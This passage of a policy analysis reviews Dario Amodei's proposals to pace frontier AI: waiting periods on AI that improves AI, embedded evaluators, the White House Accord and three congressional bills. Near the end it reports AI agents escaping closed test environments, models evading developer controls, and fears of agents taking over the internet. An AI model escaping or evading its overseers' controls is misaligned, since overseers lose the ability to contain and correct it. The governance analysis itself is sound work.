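3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

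Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that parts of the second were "legally challenging" without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The third has hardly begun, although Amodei has since welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The November essay proposes five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would apply to AI that improves AI. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Lifland quotes a method Amodei favours, which is to block models that reach certain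 capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The plan would ban fully automated AI development from the start. The government could also block a model's release, or a company's internal training or use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The plan would manage the risks of all other AI development, with more outside checking than most companies have accepted so far.

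### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The concern about authoritarian states is a good reason for democracies not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a halt that China joined and others could verify. The benefits are a better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years.

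Much therefore depends on the belief that developers can build AI safely. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

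Amodei also defends Anthropic's part in the race. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can have some of the same influence.

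### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to filter training data or make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without anyone intervening in the process or understanding it. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks that AI may soon be capable of it and that no company should do it.

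A law has to draw a line somewhere between those ends, so he suggests a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model when its latest one helps with the research, and works half as fast with the previous one. If it has to wait 60 days before using the latest model, it does 30 days' worth of work in that time, so the next model takes 150 days instead of 120. In general, a wait of w days delays each model by w × (1 − s) days, where s is the speed of research with the older model divided by the speed with the newer one, as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished.

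The waiting period would matter more if AI research became very fast. If each model helps build its successor, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, however quickly the models work. A 90-day wait allows at most four, and a 14-day wait at most 26.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment and has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones if companies kept to the waiting periods throughout the acceleration of AI research.

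| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland would prefer a longer wait, and thinks capping the compute that companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models at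 capability thresholds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A waiting period is hard to police from outside, since only the company knows which model its researchers used on a given day. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic set out its terms for independent evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

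OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anthropic's terms for METR look more generous, because an agreed scope may exclude the project an evaluator would most like to see. But OpenAI has four groups looking at its work, and a company would find it harder to win over four organisations than one.

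In the role Amodei describes, evaluators would verify that a company keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. They would have no veto over the company, so an evaluator who thought a training run was dangerous could write a critical report, but someone else would have to stop the run.

### The White House Accord and three bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. It is not specifically about superintelligence, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Roll Call reported that President Trump explained the term by saying "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

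Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The accord does not ban any class of AI system, and it is not legally binding.

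Three proposals in Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | Trigger | Power to block | Binding standards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | None; dates for hiring auditors and setting standards | None in law | No | Signed; first deadline 31 December |
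| **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan) | Government judges a model dangerous | Yes | No federal safety standards | Revised bill, no formal Republican backer |
| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Company wants to release an advanced model | Yes, by withholding approval | Approval is a legal condition of release | Introduced on 3 December |
| **SAFE AI Act** (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Company wants to deploy a model, even internally; or an emergency | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Yes, set by the government | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |

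Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require the least of the companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the first version in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have required audits and incident reports under uniform national rules, to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a patchwork of state regulation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported that version. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

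Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Organisations independent of the developer would check each advanced model, and a company could not release it without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. A licensing rule that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Amodei supports keeping existing liability law alongside regulation, but he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care.

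The draft is also the only one of the three bills that directly limits the pace of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to development. Inputs would presumably include compute, so CAISI could impose the kind of cap Lifland wants. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

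Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. All three proposals will lapse with the present Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

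None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). Amodei now agrees that states should be free to go further in most areas.

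### Who sets the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but asks why an AI company should decide how fast AI develops. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make rivals adopt practices it already follows. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it did not delay the sale.

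Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose huge fines. In his view, an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares this arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

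Anthropic's later promise not to veto METR's reports partly addresses this, and the November principles call for a law that would bind Anthropic too. The proposed waiting period is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so it would burden the company. But a law would not solve the salary problem, which would probably be worse for government evaluators. Congress could adopt a rule used in banking, where some senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

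Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, objects more broadly to voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance. He told reporters that they are "not how this works in any other industry". That is true of industries that can kill many people at once, such as chemical manufacturing. It is slightly exaggerated as a claim about every industry, since the makers of most ordinary software decide for themselves how many faults to tolerate and risk a lawsuit if they choose badly.

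Many people who don't support a ban agree with Casar on this point. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "No industry gets to police itself". The accord doesn't meet this demand, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block a dangerous model without first setting a federal safety standard.

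### Slower towards the same place

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, though he thinks the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If AI escapes control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each gives humanity 84 extra days, assuming research stops completely during each wait. If research continues at half speed, as in the example above, the gain is 42 days.

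Supporters of a slowdown reply that it gives people more time to notice danger. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, a slowdown can change the outcome. But a 14-day wait does not add a year, and on Lifland's figures neither does a wait of 60 to 90 days. Someone who accepts Amodei's reasoning should therefore want a much stricter limit than either.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. But if only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI could carry on, and the field might be delayed only slightly. This is a good reason to want a law, but Anthropic should still wait longer than 14 days, which would set it back much less than stopping.

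Opponents of regulation worry that it could let China overtake the United States. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and he intends the United States to win. The best public American models are about three months ahead of the best public Chinese ones. A 60 to 90 day wait could delay the automation of white-collar work by more than that, so China might achieve it first if it did not slow down too.

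That comparison probably overstates the danger. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and if they slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chip exports and security for this purpose. Winning the race would also do the winner little good if it could not control what it had built. But the size of the lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone. A delay of several years, which Lifland considers necessary, would need China's agreement.

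### When a slowdown becomes a ban

A slowdown becomes a moratorium once the permitted rate of progress falls to zero. Several of these proposals could be used to halt progress, at least partly. CAISI could set the limit on capability growth at zero. An agency could keep extending the waiting period, which would stop companies from using their best models for AI research, but human researchers and older models could continue. The MONITOR Act's regulator could refuse every application, though that would stop only releases.

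Having the power to stop is different from having a rule for when to use it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for this, and Anthropic would be the judge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted mandatory tests for four kinds of risk and thought tougher rules might follow if AI became more of a threat, but he didn't specify how much more. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power applies when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

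Anthropic proposed the most precise trigger for blocking a model. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

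The draft specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people would kill 10,000 on average, yet its developer could argue that the deaths were neither foreseeable nor imminent. If the evidence was inconclusive, the release would go ahead. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it. The "unacceptable risk" test in Amodei's November principles is broader but much vaguer.

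Each of these triggers would stop only one model or one company. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a broader scheme. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and other developers pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training in August because of Astra's hacking ability. Under this scheme, Anthropic and Google would probably have had to pause similar work too.

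Neither Amodei's principles nor the three bills seem to include a rule of this kind for the whole frontier. Congress could base one on events that outsiders can confirm. For example, the permitted rate of progress might fall to zero if any company's agents escaped a closed test environment twice within six months, and stay there until evaluators had confirmed a repair. OpenAI's incidents of July and September would have met that condition. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to hide escapes, so it would work only if the evaluators inside the companies could publish their findings without permission from the companies.
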